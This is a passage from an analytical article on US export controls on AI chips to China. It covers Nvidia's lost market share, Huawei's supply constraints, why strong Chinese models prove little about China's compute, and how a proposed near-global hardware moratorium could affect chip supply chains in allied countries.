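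Opponents of the controls argue that they gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Nvidia had about 90% of China's AI computing before the controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. By 2025 its market share was below 60%, and Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. In June 2026, Deng's *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* reported that the two companies were set to dominate AI server sales there. Forkast puts Nvidia's remaining share at 8%. In remarks quoted by Geopolitechs, Nvidia values the market at $50 billion, growing by about half each year, and says that China will develop its own alternatives if American companies are absent.

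Nvidia has lost the Chinese market, but this has probably not reduced its total sales much so far. McGuire notes that it could barely keep up with American demand, so it could usually find another buyer for chips it could not sell in China. The cost could grow if supply catches up with demand and Chinese programmers have become used to Huawei's software. There are early signs of this shift. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese-made chips already run some popular models and are beginning to train others. But Tom's Hardware reported that China had to back away from requiring domestic chips for training because they were not good enough.

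It is also unclear how much of Huawei's growth is due to American policy. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favors the controls, argues that Beijing would create demand for Chinese chips anyway, for instance by keeping American ones out of critical infrastructure. Beijing's behavior since then supports this. McGuire wrote in December 2025 that Beijing's refusal to import the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. Washington then approved the H200, and Beijing blocked most of those too. It may be waiting for Blackwell chips, but it now seems at least as likely that it is protecting Huawei.

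The two sides are partly talking about different controls. Restrictions on finished chips sent Chinese customers to Huawei, as the critics say, but restrictions on chipmaking tools and memory then stopped Huawei from making enough chips to supply those customers. If Washington had restricted only finished chips, the critics would probably have been right about the result.

The historical record partly supports the critics over longer periods. According to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, Western export controls during the Cold War delayed the Soviet bloc's access to technology but did not prevent it. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds little evidence that a performance gap created by controls lasts long. Yet the same paper cites a forecast that Huawei's production capacity, as a share of Nvidia's, will fall from 5.3% in 2025 to 2.2% in 2027.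 Four years of controls have shown that they limit China's supply, but not whether they will still do so in 2035.

### Why good models prove little

The quality of Chinese models is not a reliable sign of whether the controls are working, because one training run uses a tiny part of a country's computing power. Critics say the controls have failed when DeepSeek releases a strong model, and supporters say they are working when Chinese models trail American ones. But ChinaTalk estimates that China has the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, which could in principle do all the calculation for DeepSeek's V3 in about an hour. No one could actually run such a cluster, but the comparison shows that one good model is little evidence of the total, since China could have produced V3 with a tenth of the chips it has or with ten times as many.

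Developers can also improve a model without more chips by adopting published methods, finding more efficient ones, or training on a stronger model's answers. The model may also have been trained outside China, for example in Johor, Malaysia. A company with plenty of chips can still make a poor model because of bad data or bad management.

A shortage of computing power is more likely to show in what a company does with a model after training. The company might limit how much customers can use the model, charge more, or run fewer experiments for the next one. Running many AI agents at once takes a lot of computing power, even if each uses a model that was cheap to train. Chip counts and rental contracts are imprecise, but they measure this capacity more directly than benchmark scores do.

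### A ban on most of the world

The moratorium bill would refuse hardware to nearly every country, which at first could restrict supply more than the controls on China did. Rented and smuggled chips make up just over half of ChinaTalk's total, and most of them reached Chinese users because somebody outside China could buy them legally. Under a wide ban, few such buyers would remain. Countries could keep using the chips they already had, but AI chips typically last only a few years.

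Other countries could not simply switch to Huawei either. If 18% of AI computing power keeps going to countries other than the United States and China, they would receive about 4.1 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia's 2026 output. Huawei's entire 2026 output would cover about a fifth of that, and Chinese customers already want everything Huawei makes.

China's experience is a poor guide to the longer-term effects of the controls, because the newly restricted countries would include those that make the equipment and parts China lacks. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal. South Korea has the two largest HBM makers. According to the American Action Forum,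 Europe and Japan each account for 24% of the value added in chipmaking equipment, and the United States accounts for 41%.

These countries would still need American tools and design software, so they could not replace Nvidia quickly. But together they would start from a far stronger position than China did in 2022, with many more customers to pay for the work. They would also have less reason to keep withholding supplies from China. The present controls depend on Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands withholding chips, memory and machines, and Washington would be asking them to continue while it cut off their own data centers. If even one of them stopped cooperating, Huawei might get the memory it needs.

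China has also had to catch up with a growing American supply of computing power. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and most of it has gone to the United States. The moratorium bill would halt new AI data centers there, so American capacity would grow much more slowly. Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents a year are now too few to keep China from falling further behind, but they could then begin to close the gap.
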